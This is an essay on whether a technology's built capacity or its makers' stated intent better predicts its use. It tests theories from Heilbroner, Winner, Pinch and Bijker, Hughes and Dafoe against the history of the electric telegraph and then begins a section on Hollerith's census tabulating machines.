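# Does built capacity or stated intent better predict how a technology is used?

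## What is being compared, and two accounts of how technologies find their uses

People who build a technology usually declare a purpose for it in a patent, prospectus, speech or contract, but it can nearly always do other things as well. Historians and sociologists of technology have argued for more than half a century about what determines how a technology ends up being used. One practical question in that debate is whether the builders' declared purpose or the technology's capabilities better predict its use. The answer matters because some laws and contracts base duties on a technology's stated purpose, while others base them on its size or capability.

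John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, introduced the air-filled bicycle tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. According to the course notes in UMSL's *The Social Construction*, few people liked it because it was ugly, awkward to engineer and impractical, and the sporting cyclists who might have bought it did not mind being shaken. They were won over when they found that it made them faster. A forecast based on Dunlop's stated purpose would have been wrong about who would adopt the tyre first and why. But the tyre did cure vibration, and most people who ride on one today are glad of that, so the stated purpose was not a bad guide in the long run.

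### The terms

*Built capacity* is what an installed technology can do without major rebuilding, whatever its owner says it is for. The definition excludes major rebuilding because otherwise almost any use would count. An owner with enough money can turn a power station into an art gallery, but gallery space isn't part of the station's capacity. *Fungibility* is how easily an owner can switch capacity between uses. A warehouse can go from storing shoes to storing books in an afternoon, while an oil refinery can do little except refine oil.

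*Stated intent* is the purpose that builders, funders or owners declare in public, in a contract or in a legal filing. It can differ from what they privately want. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) retells a case from Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick installed pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000, apparently to modernise the factory. The machines, run by unskilled workers, made worse castings than the old process at higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. By then they had broken the local union of skilled iron moulders, as he had wanted. An observer who assumed he bought the machines for efficiency would have misjudged their purpose, which was clear from his letters. So even if stated intent turns out to predict use badly, intentions may still matter.

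*Actual use* is what people do with the technology, measured where possible by each use's share of traffic, output or spending. The choice of measure can change the answer. If nine-tenths of the data on a cable is video but most of the cable's income comes from banks, either video or banking could defensibly be called its main use.

The *controller* is whoever can decide, at a given time, how to use the capacity. Control can pass from the builder to someone else through a sale, bankruptcy, an election or a war. The new controller gets the equipment but may not be bound by the builder's declared intent, because a declaration binds, at most, the people who made it and those who have agreed to honour it.

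### What "predicts better" can mean

A forecaster might want to know which uses are possible, which will come first, or which will dominate after ten or twenty years. Built capacity can predict better than stated intent for one of these questions but not for another.

Built capacity is the better predictor of possible uses almost by definition, since nobody can do with a machine what the machine cannot do. Builders sometimes declare purposes that their equipment cannot serve, and examining the equipment is then more informative than reading the prospectus. Stated intent starts with a large advantage in predicting the first use, because the builder normally still controls the equipment and has normally lined up customers before building it. The main dispute is over the dominant use a decade or two later, when the equipment may have changed hands, prices have moved, and outsiders have had time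 to find other uses for it.

It helps to have a way of keeping score. Suppose an installation has five possible uses and its owners declare one of them. A forecaster who looks only at capacity, and knows nothing else, gives each use 20%. A forecaster who trusts the owners gives the declared use 80% and the four others 5% each. Years later someone measures the share of actual use that went to each purpose. The average logarithmic score multiplies each actual share, p, by the natural logarithm of the share that the forecaster gave it, q, and adds up the results:

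S = p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + p₅ ln q₅

Scores are zero or negative, and scores closer to zero are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest expectations.

The capacity forecaster scores ln 0.2, or about −1.61, whatever happens, because every logarithm in the sum is the same. The intent forecaster's score depends on s, the share that the declared use really took:

S = s ln 0.8 + (1 − s) ln 0.05

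If the declared use took exactly half, this comes to ½ ln (0.8 × 0.05) = ½ ln 0.04 = ln 0.2, and the two forecasters tie. The intent forecaster wins if the share is above half, and the capacity forecaster wins if it is below.

| Share of actual use that went to the declared purpose | Capacity forecaster | Intent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.61 | −3.00 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −2.44 |
| 50% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
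| 80% | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 100% | −1.61 | −0.22 |

The tie at one half depends on the particular numbers chosen. A forecaster who trusts the owners less, giving the declared use 60% and each of the others 10%, ties when the declared use takes only about 39% of the capacity. One who trusts them much more, giving the declared use 96% and each of the others 1%, needs it to take about 66%. A forecaster who gives the declared use 100% scores minus infinity if any of the capacity goes elsewhere, and a rule that takes a declared purpose entirely at face value makes the same forecast.

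Equal odds are the crudest forecast from capacity, because they treat a use with many paying customers and a use that nobody has asked for as equally likely. Suppose that the declared use ends up with 30%, a second use with 60%, and the other three share the last 10%. Equal odds still score −1.61, and the intent forecaster does worse, at −2.16. Suppose a third forecaster learns in advance that only the first two uses have customers with money, puts 40% on each, and splits the rest evenly among the other three. That forecaster scores about −1.10. Perfect foresight of the shares would score about −1.01, so knowing which uses have customers who will pay closes most of the gap between equal odds and perfect foresight.

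Few historical records are good enough to make the second decimal place meaningful. The exercise does show that stated intent has to account for roughly half of actual use before trusting it is better than knowing nothing, and that the interesting forecasts start from capacity and add something to it. Who will pay, who has power and who has rivals are facts about a society, and the two main schools of thought disagree about how far such facts can be inferred from the equipment.

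### Technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes society. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, the sociologists who edited the collection *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), separated the claim that technical change happens without social causes from the claim that it causes social change. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

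In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended a moderate form of both. He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists, and asked how much of it was true. Heilbroner thought that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, in which no society reaches the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. He offered three kinds of evidence for this, though he did not call it proof. Inventors working apart often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Technological leaps are rare; nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to get power from the atom. And scientists can often say in broad terms what will be feasible in twenty-five years.

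Heilbroner explained the evidence with two constraints, which are the stronger part of his case. People cannot build what nobody yet knows how to build, or what their workshops cannot make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam-driven toy some seventeen centuries before James Watt had an engine. But an economical engine needs an industry that can cast and bore large iron parts accurately. Hero had no such industry, and even Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder.

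Heilbroner was more careful about the claim that machines shape society. A steam-mill needs workers who come to one place and keep the machine's hours, and managers to coordinate them, but it does not determine who owns it. The Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, and Heilbroner suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

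Heilbroner makes an important concession about use, though. The general level of technology may follow a path of its own, he wrote, "but its areas of application certainly reflect social influences." His example is making goods from interchangeable parts. The French introduced the method and the English developed it independently, but it did not take root in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder it. So this kind of determinism makes a strong claim about which capacities will exist and roughly when, but only a weak one about how people will use them. Citing Heilbroner for the view that capacity decides use goes well beyond what he argued.

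Winner argued that some technologies are flexible, meaning that people could have built them otherwise, and that the choice of design favours one group over another. His well-known example is Robert Moses, who for decades controlled the building of roads and parks around New York. Moses put overpasses on the Long Island parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Buses stood twelve feet tall, so people who depended on them, many of them poor or Black, could not easily reach the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, arguing that parkway rules kept buses off the roads anyway. Even if Joerges is right, a builder can design a structure to carry out an intention, and the structure can go on restricting use long after the builder has died. In such cases, built capacity and intent are not competing explanations, because the intent is part of what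 was built.

Winner's bolder claim concerned technologies that leave no such latitude. He distinguished technologies that *require* certain political arrangements from those that are only *strongly compatible* with them. The atom bomb is an example of the first kind, because its destructive power requires a closed and rigid chain of command under any kind of government. Solar power is an example of the second, since its advocates say that it suits local democracy but not that it cannot work otherwise. Plutonium as a reactor fuel falls somewhere between, because the risk of theft would give governments a standing reason for background checks, surveillance and wiretaps.

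This may help us identify who can control a technology, though not directly what people will use it for. If only a state-like organisation with guards can hold plutonium, then the list of likely controllers is short, and so is the list of purposes they are likely to have. But Winner notes that things are "required" only relative to people's determination to keep a system running smoothly. Requirements also depend on context. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but a ship tied up at the dock "needs only a caretaker."

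Neither Heilbroner nor Winner explains much about what would push capacity towards one use over another. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out to supply a mechanism in a 2015 article, calling it *military–economic adaptationism*. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe presented it as a reply to the old anti-determinist argument that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through. Dafoe agreed that technology only opens the door, but said that competition forces people through it. When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it. If one group gains an advantage by using it in a particular way, the others sooner or later have to copy that use or lose resources to that group. Dafoe pictured layers of selection, with local choices and culture lower down, economic and military rivalry above them, and the natural environment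 at the top. A way of life can drift for a long time at the lower levels before pressure from a higher one cuts it short.

The main historical case is Japan. In Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns, and kept the country on that course for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon, and within about fifteen years Japan had a new regime determined to learn Western industry. Japan had a real choice about whether to make guns, but only for as long as outsiders allowed it.

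The story simplifies the history, because guns never vanished from Tokugawa Japan. Many villages kept them to drive off boar and deer. While the particular group that controlled guns had no rivals to fear, these weapons were used for generations as farm tools, though they could still have been used for war.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not choose its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern period, but said that much of the effect of both military and economic competition comes from anticipation. People model what rivals would do to them and adjust beforehand, as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. This is plausible, but as Dafoe acknowledged, it makes the theory harder to test, because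 an adopter who fears rivals and one who simply admires power or profit will behave alike. The evidence for the theory is strongest where the rivals are visible and the losers can be counted.

### Social shaping

The opposing family of views, *social shaping*, holds that social groups, institutions and choices decide a technology's form and uses. The name comes from MacKenzie and Wajcman's collection, which includes the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's example of the refrigerator. In the 1920s, a silent gas refrigerator with no moving parts was a workable design, but the electric model with a noisy compressor won the American market. General Electric and other large firms with an interest in selling electrical goods had the money to develop and advertise the electric model, while the makers of gas refrigerators were few and poorly funded. On this reading, corporate resources decided which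 design won, because technical merit did not settle the question.

Pinch and Bijker (1984) developed the approach furthest, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They asked which groups attached a meaning to an object and what problems each group had with it. Their main case was the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, young men "of means and nerve" rode the high-wheeled "Ordinary", mainly for sport. Convention restricted women to tricycles, though a magazine columnist in 1885 allowed that a young lady might perhaps be excused for riding a bicycle if she had no other way of getting to church. Another group hated the machines, and threw stones or pushed sticks into the wheels. The same object meant different things to each group, and Pinch and Bijker called this openness to different interpretations and designs *interpretive flexibility*.

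Pinch and Bijker called the end of this flexibility *closure*, which happens when the groups involved stop seeing a problem. Most histories date the low-wheeled safety bicycle to 1884, but its design took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. In 1879 it was one odd, crocodile-shaped machine among many two- and three-wheelers. By 1898, "safety bicycle" meant a bicycle with a low diamond frame, a rear chain and air tyres. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, summarise the two ways Pinch and Bijker thought closure comes about. In rhetorical closure, somebody announces that the problem no longer exists, and people believe it. In closure by redefinition, people attach the object to a different problem that it does solve. Dunlop's tyre is the standard example of redefinition. The crowd at the racetrack laughed at the first air tyres until they won, and from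 then on people saw the tyre as a way to go faster.

This is hard to apply to the use of installed equipment, because the safety bicycle was a new machine, so the change from sport to transport came with a change of hardware. Most of the classic studies in this tradition are about design. Klein and Kleinman cite an exception, a 1996 study by Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch of cars in the American countryside. Farm men adapted cars as mobile sources of power. The makers had sold a vehicle, but its engine could also drive other machinery, and users who had such work to do found that use themselves.

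Klein and Kleinman sympathise with the approach, but their criticism of it matters most for prediction. Pinch and Bijker's scheme treats the relevant groups as if they had equal say, and it tends to miss groups that were excluded from the process. It also explains the winning design by saying that the groups reached consensus, without explaining why they agreed on that design. The 1984 account of the bicycle dealt mostly with two sets of potential riders, while Bijker's 1995 account gave larger roles to manufacturers, Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. If the list of groups that mattered can grow this much in hindsight, nobody could have drawn it up reliably beforehand. A forecaster using the 1984 scheme would know that several uses were possible but have no grounds for judging which were more likely.

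To remedy this, Klein and Kleinman look at the formal and informal rules that give resources to some actors and withhold them from others. This makes the social account much more useful for forecasting, because it directs attention to who holds the patents, capital and legal authority, meaning the controller and whoever can put pressure on the controller. It also brings the account closer to Dafoe's than either side's vocabulary suggests.

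### Momentum, and the question of scale

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, held a position he called *technological momentum*, which lies between the two families. A young system responds to its surroundings. Hughes compared Berlin, Chicago and London before the First World War and found three quite different arrangements built on the same electrical knowledge. London's supply, for example, was split among many small local undertakings because local government there was strong. As a system grows, it gathers trained staff, sunk capital, suppliers, regulations and customers, and becomes harder to redirect. Social shaping therefore describes a system well when it is young, and something like determinism describes it once it matures. Winner similarly observed that people have the most latitude when they first introduce a technology, and lose nearly all of it once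 they have invested money, installed equipment and formed habits.

Hughes's essay on momentum, published in Smith (1994), *Does Technology Drive History?*, includes an example of capacity that outlasted its intended use. During the First World War the United States wanted its own supply of nitrogen compounds for explosives. The government chose a process that needed a great deal of electricity, so it began building a hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The war ended before the dam had produced any power, leaving the government with a very large and expensive capacity that no longer had its declared purpose. Henry Ford offered to take it over, Congress argued about it for years, and in 1933 it became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that sold electricity across a region.

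Muscle Shoals also shows that capacity alone does not determine who will use a technology. The dam made it very likely that somebody would generate power there, but it took a political fight and a change of president to settle whether that would be Ford or the federal government.

The two families may disagree partly because they study different time scales. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study events close up, through interviews and the records of particular decisions, tend to conclude that choices and ideas matter most, while scholars who study centuries tend to find patterns that no single choice changes. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He compared them to researchers studying waves, where one group studies wind, another studies thrown stones, and a third says the Moon raises the water. The wind and stone researchers would be wrong to dismiss the Moon just because they never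 see it push the water.

Britain's electricity supply fits the picture. The local arrangements that Hughes described were a real choice, in keeping with British politics, and they lasted for decades, until they became too expensive and the country moved to a national grid. Someone who studied only the first twenty years would have explained the result by social choices, though over sixty years it might have looked inevitable. Dafoe also argues, presumably against Hughes's view, that writers often overstate path dependence, the idea that early accidents lock in a technology's later course, because the path people took was often the cheapest one anyway.

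### What each account predicts

We can test these accounts against the telegraph, census machines, nuclear plants, optical fibre and cloud platforms, provided we say in advance what would count against each account.

If competition determines which uses survive, owners in different countries should converge on the same dominant uses, whatever their founders declared. The declared purpose should fade fastest where the controller has rivals and last longest where a monopoly or a secure state protects it. It would count against Dafoe if rivals with the same equipment settled on quite different uses for decades without any of them being put at a disadvantage. Heilbroner's version predicts only that capacities will arrive in a similar order everywhere, and leaves their application largely open.

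If groups and institutions decide how a technology is used, the same equipment should serve different purposes in different places, and its use should change when its controller changes, even if the hardware stays the same. It would count against this account if an installation passed from a company to a government, or from one regime to its enemy, and kept doing exactly what it did before. If Winner's stronger claim is right, we should expect to find a guarded, centralised organisation in control wherever people handle weapons-grade material, in both democracies and dictatorships. This prediction is narrower and easier to check.

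Hughes's account of momentum implies that the better predictor depends on a system's age. Stated intent should predict use well in the first years. Later, owners and outsiders should be reluctant to scrap existing capacity and quick to find new uses for it, so that capacity influences which new uses are available. A large, mature system that its owners redirected quickly and cheaply would be evidence against Hughes's account, unless the system was highly fungible to begin with.

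Builders try to declare purposes that will pay. If the declared use still dominates after twenty years, the declaration may have bound people to it, or the builders may have guessed correctly where the money was. That outcome fits every account and so tests none of them. Cases become informative when the declared use differs from the one that pays best, or when the equipment changes hands.

The five cases are also not a random sample. Historians write about the census machine that served a purpose nobody had announced, and seldom about the thousands of bridges, mills and waterworks that were used for fifty years as their builders said they would be. A tally of famous cases will therefore make stated intent look like a worse guide than it is for technology in general.

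## The electric telegraph

The electric telegraph is a good first test because its promoters wrote down what they wanted it for, and companies and governments in many countries then ran much the same equipment under different rules.

A simple line has a battery, a long wire and an electromagnet at the far end. When the sender presses a key, the circuit closes and current flows through a coil wound round a piece of soft iron, which acts as a magnet only while the current lasts. The magnet pulls a lever, which presses a pen against a moving strip of paper. A quick press leaves a dot and a longer one leaves a dash. In *The American Electro Magnetic Telegraph* (1845), Alfred Vail, who had helped Samuel Morse build the system, called the electromagnet the basis of the whole invention.

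The apparatus responds only to the timing of the current. A wheat price and a death notice travel in the same dots and dashes, and the operator can switch from one to the other with no extra effort. Few kinds of equipment move between uses more easily. Time on the wire was scarce, because an early line carried one message at a time and most customers wanted it during the same few hours. Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, wrote in its 1869 pamphlet *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems* that an ordinary wire handled forty or fifty messages an hour for about five busy hours a day.

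### What the promoters declared

In February 1837 the US House of Representatives asked the Treasury whether the country should have a system of telegraphs. France had been sending messages since the 1790s along chains of towers with movable arms, and the Treasury Secretary, Levi Woodbury, evidently had something similar in mind, since the word "telegraph" did not yet suggest electricity. In a circular to customs officers, ships' captains and others, he asked about signalling by cannon in fog and by rockets or fires at night. According to Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*, 17 of the 18 replies assumed an optical telegraph worked by human effort. The other came from Morse, then a painter and professor in New York, who proposed electricity.

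Morse also told Woodbury that the Post Office should run the telegraph, because the mail existed for "the rapid and regular transmission of intelligence" and the telegraph was another means to the same end. Senders would pay a kind of postage by the word, and he expected the wires to be in use almost constantly, day and night. Woodbury reported to Congress that December that a telegraph would be useful to commerce and government and essential to the army in wartime, and he too favoured the Post Office. In April 1838 the House Committee on Commerce argued that the invention had so much power for good and evil that "the Government alone" should control it. Francis O. J. Smith, the congressman who presented the committee's report, was one of Morse's first financial backers. For most of a decade, Morse tried to sell his patent rights to Congress as the start of a national network.

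In Britain, Charles Wheatstone and William Cooke were aiming at a different customer, the railways. By 1844 they had installed special-purpose electric telegraphs on several lines, and in 1845 a group of investors paid £115,000 for a major stake in their system, expecting to license it to railway companies for large fees. Invention & Technology attributes the difference to funding. Such investors were scarce in the United States, where Congress was one of the few bodies that could plausibly buy a telegraph patent.

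So two sets of promoters with similar devices declared different purposes, each chosen to suit whoever might pay. Nobody could have inferred either purpose from the equipment. But the equipment would have arrived whatever Morse did. Vail's history lists five rival electric telegraphs under 1837 alone. Heilbroner cited this kind of simultaneous invention as evidence that technical knowledge follows its own path.

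### The government declines

Congress eventually gave Morse $30,000 for a trial line of about 40 miles between Washington and Baltimore, and he opened it in May 1844. Both main parties held their presidential conventions in Baltimore that spring, and Smith made sure the news came to Washington by wire. Crowds filled Morse's office to hear it. Congress still declined to pay for an extension to New York, in June 1844 and again in February 1845.

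In 1845 Congress voted $8,000 to keep the existing line going under the Postmaster General (United States Postal Service, *Telegraph*, 2008). At the end of that year Morse offered the government his telegraph for $100,000. Postmaster General Cave Johnson refused, saying he was not satisfied that "its revenues can be made equal to its expenditures" at any rate of postage. The trial line was a poor basis for that judgement, because Washington and Baltimore were close together and already had an excellent postal service, so few people would pay extra for speed. Johnson, short of money, sold the line in 1847.

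Morse turned to Amos Kendall, a former Postmaster General, to find private capital. Kendall failed to interest anyone in a single national system and sold the patent rights piecemeal to regional investors. By 1851, according to the economic historian Tomas Nonnenmacher, there were 75 American telegraph companies, with three or four competing on some routes. A message from Boston to St. Louis might pass over the lines of five firms, any of which could garble or lose it without taking the blame. Mergers reduced that problem and raised profits. By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its last two large competitors.

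Therefore, neither Morse's stated purpose nor the committee's claim that government alone should control the telegraph predicted who would own it in the United States. Western Union, a private company, held ninety per cent of the American market, so the telegraph, powerful as it was, did not require state control in Winner's sense and was compatible with either state or private ownership.

The Post Office plan was the better forecast of what people would send. Vail, who helped run the trial line, wrote that its first year's traffic included messages from merchants, congressmen, banks, brokers and the police, together with court summonses, doctors' consultations, inquiries about sick relatives, and every other kind of message that people usually sent by mail. He gave no numbers, and he had an interest in making the line look useful to everybody. Trade seems to have dominated once private companies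 were in charge. Du Boff (1980), in *Business Demand and the Development of the Telegraph in the United States*, cites five newspaper columns of telegraphic news from 1847 and 1848 in which 38 of the 50 items concerned prices, shipping or other market conditions. Newspapers printed what their readers would pay for, so this isn't a fair sample of private messages, but the companies also saw their customers mainly as people in business. In 1848 one company's directors rejected a proposal to cut rates because telegraph users were not of a class to "regard the cost".

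American railways for years ignored train control, the use that the British had put first. Nonnenmacher dates their adoption of the telegraph to 1851, and before then they mostly regarded the wires beside their tracks as a nuisance that sagged and caused accidents. Du Boff quotes an engineer's complaint that in 1852 more passengers died on the railways of New York state than on all those of Britain. Once American railways adopted the telegraph, dispatchers who knew where every train was could safely run traffic in both directions on one track. Nonnenmacher cites an estimate that laying a second track across the country in 1893 would have cost $957 million, while the book value of the whole of Western Union was $123 million. Measured by money saved, train control may have been the telegraph's most important American use, although it would barely show in a count of paid messages.

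### The same apparatus in France and Belgium

Western Union wrote its 1869 pamphlet to oppose bills in Congress for a government telegraph. The company argued that private owners served the public better than states did, and printed a table of 1866 traffic as evidence. The last column here shows that table's message counts divided by its population figures.

| Country | Main owner in 1866 | Messages | Population | Messages per 100 people |
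|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies | 12,904,770 | 31,148,047 | 41.4 |
| Switzerland | State | 668,916 | 2,534,240 | 26.4 |
| Belgium | State | 1,128,005 | 4,530,228 | 24.9 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | Companies | 5,781,189 | 29,591,009 | 19.5 |
| Prussia | State | 1,964,003 | 17,739,913 | 11.1 |
| France | State | 2,842,554 | 38,302,625 | 7.4 |

On these figures Americans sent 0.41 messages per person, more than five times the French rate of 0.07. But the company had a strong incentive to make the gap look wide, and its American figures are doubtful. The pamphlet gives Western Union's traffic as 10.1 million messages in the year to June 1867. *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States*, a historical series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives only 5.9 million for 1867. If Western Union had nine-tenths of the market,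 that implies about 6.5 million messages in the whole country, or 0.21 per person. The true rate would be lower, because the pamphlet's population figure is close to the 1860 census count and the country had grown since.

The corrected American rate is about the same as Britain's and Belgium's. The Belgian total includes messages that only passed through the country, but without them Belgium's figure is still about 22. So state ownership did not by itself keep people from using the telegraph. France is different, since even the lower American figure is nearly three times the French one.

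The French government had let the public use its lines since the early 1850s, but senders had to prove their identity and write in ordinary, intelligible language, and clerks copied every message in full. A station director could refuse a message on grounds of public order or morality, writing a reason such as "political" on it, or withhold one that had already arrived. Government messages went first, and the state could suspend private correspondence altogether. Anyone who signalled from place to place without permission risked up to a year in prison. Western Union, which was not a neutral source on the subject, reported that people called the wires the fingers of the police.

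The plain-language rule banned a use that the equipment allowed. Morse had listed secrecy among the advantages of his system in 1837, and by 1845 promoters in America had published codes of stock commercial phrases, which made merchants' messages shorter as well as private. Denmark, where the state ran most of the stations, accepted messages in cipher. French stations could have sent coded grain orders as easily as Danish ones, but the controller forbade it.

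It is hard to say how much of the low French traffic came from these rules, because French prices were also high. An inland message in France cost 1.90 francs on average in 1866, while the Belgian state charged half a franc for twenty words. Belgium also has an official breakdown of messages by purpose, which is missing for most countries. It appears in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Prorogation de la loi du 1er mars 1851*, a March 1870 government report asking parliament to renew the state's power to set telegraph charges.

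| Purpose of telegrams, Belgium, 1869 | Inland | To and from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Private and family | 59½% | 28¼% |
| Commerce | 34% | 56¼% |
| Stock exchange | 5% | 12½% |
| Newspapers | 1% | 2¼% |
| Government | ½% | ¾% |

The minister noted that this contradicted a common belief that governments, brokers and newspapers were the telegraph's main customers. Families and friends were by far the largest group on inland lines, but before the state began cutting its charges, private and commercial messages had equal shares of inland traffic. The inland charge then fell from 1.50 francs to 1 franc in 1863, and to half a franc at the end of 1865. By 1869 Belgians sent about 1.1 million inland telegrams a year, more than ten times the number in 1862. Each one cost the state about 86 centimes to handle and brought in about 54. Profits on foreign and transit messages covered the loss, so merchants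 who telegraphed abroad were in effect subsidizing family messages at home.

Half a franc was worth about ten American cents. Western Union charged an average of $1.09 per message in 1867, though usually over much longer distances. The directors who declined to cut rates in 1848 and the Belgian ministers who repeatedly cut them had similar wires, but their prices attracted different customers.

This is good evidence for Klein and Kleinman's version of social shaping, which looks at who controls the resources and under what rules. It is less damaging to Dafoe's competitive account than it may seem, because traders used the telegraph heavily in every country with usable records, whatever the state had built it for. In 1866, the highest-earning of the 46 telegraph stations in Paris was in the Place de la Bourse, by the stock exchange, and it collected about 7% of all French telegraph receipts.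 The pressure towards commercial use was general, though governments could slow that use or dilute it with other traffic.

### Four messages on one wire

Morse wrongly predicted that the wires would have little rest. Business messages were worthless if they arrived after business hours, so American lines were crowded from about nine in the morning until three in the afternoon and nearly idle afterwards. Companies offered reduced night rates, but few people wanted a telegram sent at midnight, so working capacity went largely unused.

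In the 1870s Thomas Edison, working for Western Union, found a way to increase capacity during the hours customers wanted. His quadruplex sent four messages at once over one wire, two in each direction. Of the two messages going the same way, one travelled as changes in the current's direction and the other as changes in its strength, and each receiving instrument responded to only one kind of change. Western Union roughly quadrupled the number of circuits on its main routes without stringing more wire. According to the historian David Hochfelder's *Partners in Crime*, it used the surplus to lease whole circuits to financial firms, which could then send as much as they liked between their own offices.

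These firms also wanted tickers, cheap printing telegraphs that put prices from the floor of an exchange onto a paper strip in a broker's office. Edward Calahan invented the ticker in the late 1860s, and Western Union's inventors had perfected it by the mid-1870s. After about 1880 the company marketed tickers and leased wires aggressively, and they became its most profitable business.

Many of the customers were bucket shops, where patrons bet a few dollars on whether the latest ticker price of wheat or a railway share would rise or fall. No wheat or shares changed hands. The shop took the other side of the bet and paid out or collected according to the next prices from the exchange. Bucket shop owners said they were small independent brokers who had opened speculation to ordinary people. They charged lower commissions than the exchanges' brokers and accepted much smaller trades. By 1890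 reformers estimated that there were 5,000 bucket shops, with at least one in every town of 10,000 people. Some belonged to chains with a hundred branches or more. One shop in St. Louis provided about half of Western Union's telegraph income in the city.

In 1890 Western Union's president, Norvin Green, told a congressional committee that just under half of the company's messages were "purely speculative", including share dealing, wheat and cotton futures, and horse-racing odds. The company sent 55.9 million messages that year, according to FRED, so his estimate implies about 27 million speculative ones. But Western Union's accounts did not separate brokers from bucket shops. The company also had something to gain from suggesting that its typical customer was a speculator who needed no public subsidy, because it was fighting bills for a government telegraph, which came up in almost every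 session of Congress. On the other hand, a count of messages may leave out much of what went over the tickers and leased wires, where the company made most of its money, so speculation could account for more than half of its income.

In 1869, stock-exchange telegrams made up 5% of Belgian inland traffic, far below Green's figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Belgian count predates the quadruplex and some Belgian commercial messages were probably speculative too. But the difference is large enough that some of it must be real.

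How well stated intent predicted the telegraph's use depends on how broadly Morse's purpose is read. If he meant a public message service for ordinary correspondence and trade, that use accounted for a little over half of Western Union's traffic in 1890. This is almost exactly the break-even point for the forecaster in the previous section who put 80% on the declared use. But Morse wrote of transmitting intelligence, which could include bets on wheat prices. On that reading his forecast was nearly perfect but also nearly uninformative, because a purpose that broad only describes what the wire can do.

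Hughes's idea of momentum fits this episode fairly well. Western Union already had its offices, staff and routes in place, and when an invention gave it more circuits than its message business needed, it looked for new customers instead of leaving the extra circuits idle. The company changed direction quickly for a system of its size because its equipment could be put to new uses with little rebuilding. Owners of later networks with spare capacity have faced the same choice.

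### The price quotations

The exchanges hated the bucket shops, partly because they took business away. By 1889 the price of a seat on the New York Stock Exchange had fallen from $34,000 to $18,000, and membership of the Chicago Board of Trade, the main grain exchange, from $2,500 to $800. In August 1887 the Board's president, Abner Wright, threw the instruments of two telegraph companies out of the building. One night that December he found some unexplained cables in the basement, took them for telegraph lines, and cut them with an axe.

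Cutting cables would not have been enough, because the Board needed the telegraph as much as the bucket shops did. Grain dealers across the country used its prices because the ticker brought them, and if the Board stopped sending them out, dealers might turn to New York or St. Louis. It needed to supply some customers and refuse others on the same network. In 1882 it had rewritten its contracts with the telegraph companies to give itself a veto over who received its quotations. Western Union was reluctant to lose the shops as customers, and the shops went to court. Between 1883 and 1903 judges repeatedly held that the shops had as much right to the prices as brokers did, because the judges could see little difference between the two kinds of trading. In 1903 a federal appeal court ruled that most dealings on the Board's own floor were essentially gambling, and that the Board did not come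 to court "with clean hands".

The US Supreme Court ruled in May 1905 that the Board owned its quotations and could supply or deny them to anyone it wished. It reasoned that speculation on the exchanges served a useful public purpose, while bucket-shop trades were mere wagers. The exchanges spent the next few years tracing shops and cutting off their prices, and the shops soon disappeared. The wires and tickers could serve a bucket shop just as well after the ruling, so a forecaster who looked only at the equipment would have had no reason to expect the change.

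Hochfelder argues that the exchanges won by persuading the country that they were a legitimate part of the economy, and that large technological systems had little to do with it. Pinch and Bijker would probably have called this agreement about what the exchanges were "closure." Hochfelder seems right about how the exchanges won, but they would have had nothing to fight over if the telegraph had not made it possible to bet in Spokane on a price set in Chicago a moment earlier.

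The ruling applied only to the property it protected. In 1904 Western Union had taken in $2 million from supplying racing results. It later stopped sending them directly to betting rooms but kept leasing circuits to gambling syndicates that sent the results themselves. In 1950 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission was still criticising the company for earning more than $1 million a year from those leases.

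## Census machines and population registers

Census records last for decades, unlike telegrams, which mattered for a few hours. Whoever holds the records later can use them to answer questions the original collectors never asked. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 US census, built machines that made such questions easier to answer.

Clerks on the 1880 census made tally marks in small squares and added them up, and they had to go through the returns again for each new combination of facts. Enumerators had recorded whether people were single, married, widowed or divorced, but the Census Office never had the money to count the answers. Hollerith's *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889) proposed his method for the 1890 census, which would cover more than 62 million people.

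### How the machine counted and selected

Each person got a card of about 3 by 5½ inches, which Hollerith divided into quarter-inch squares. One square stood for "male" and another for "female", and a clerk punched a hole in the one that applied. Age took two sets of ten squares, so holes at 2 in the first set and 1 in the second meant 21. All cards from one enumerator's district had the same combination of holes to identify the district. A clerk also numbered the cards to match the people on the enumerator's written return.

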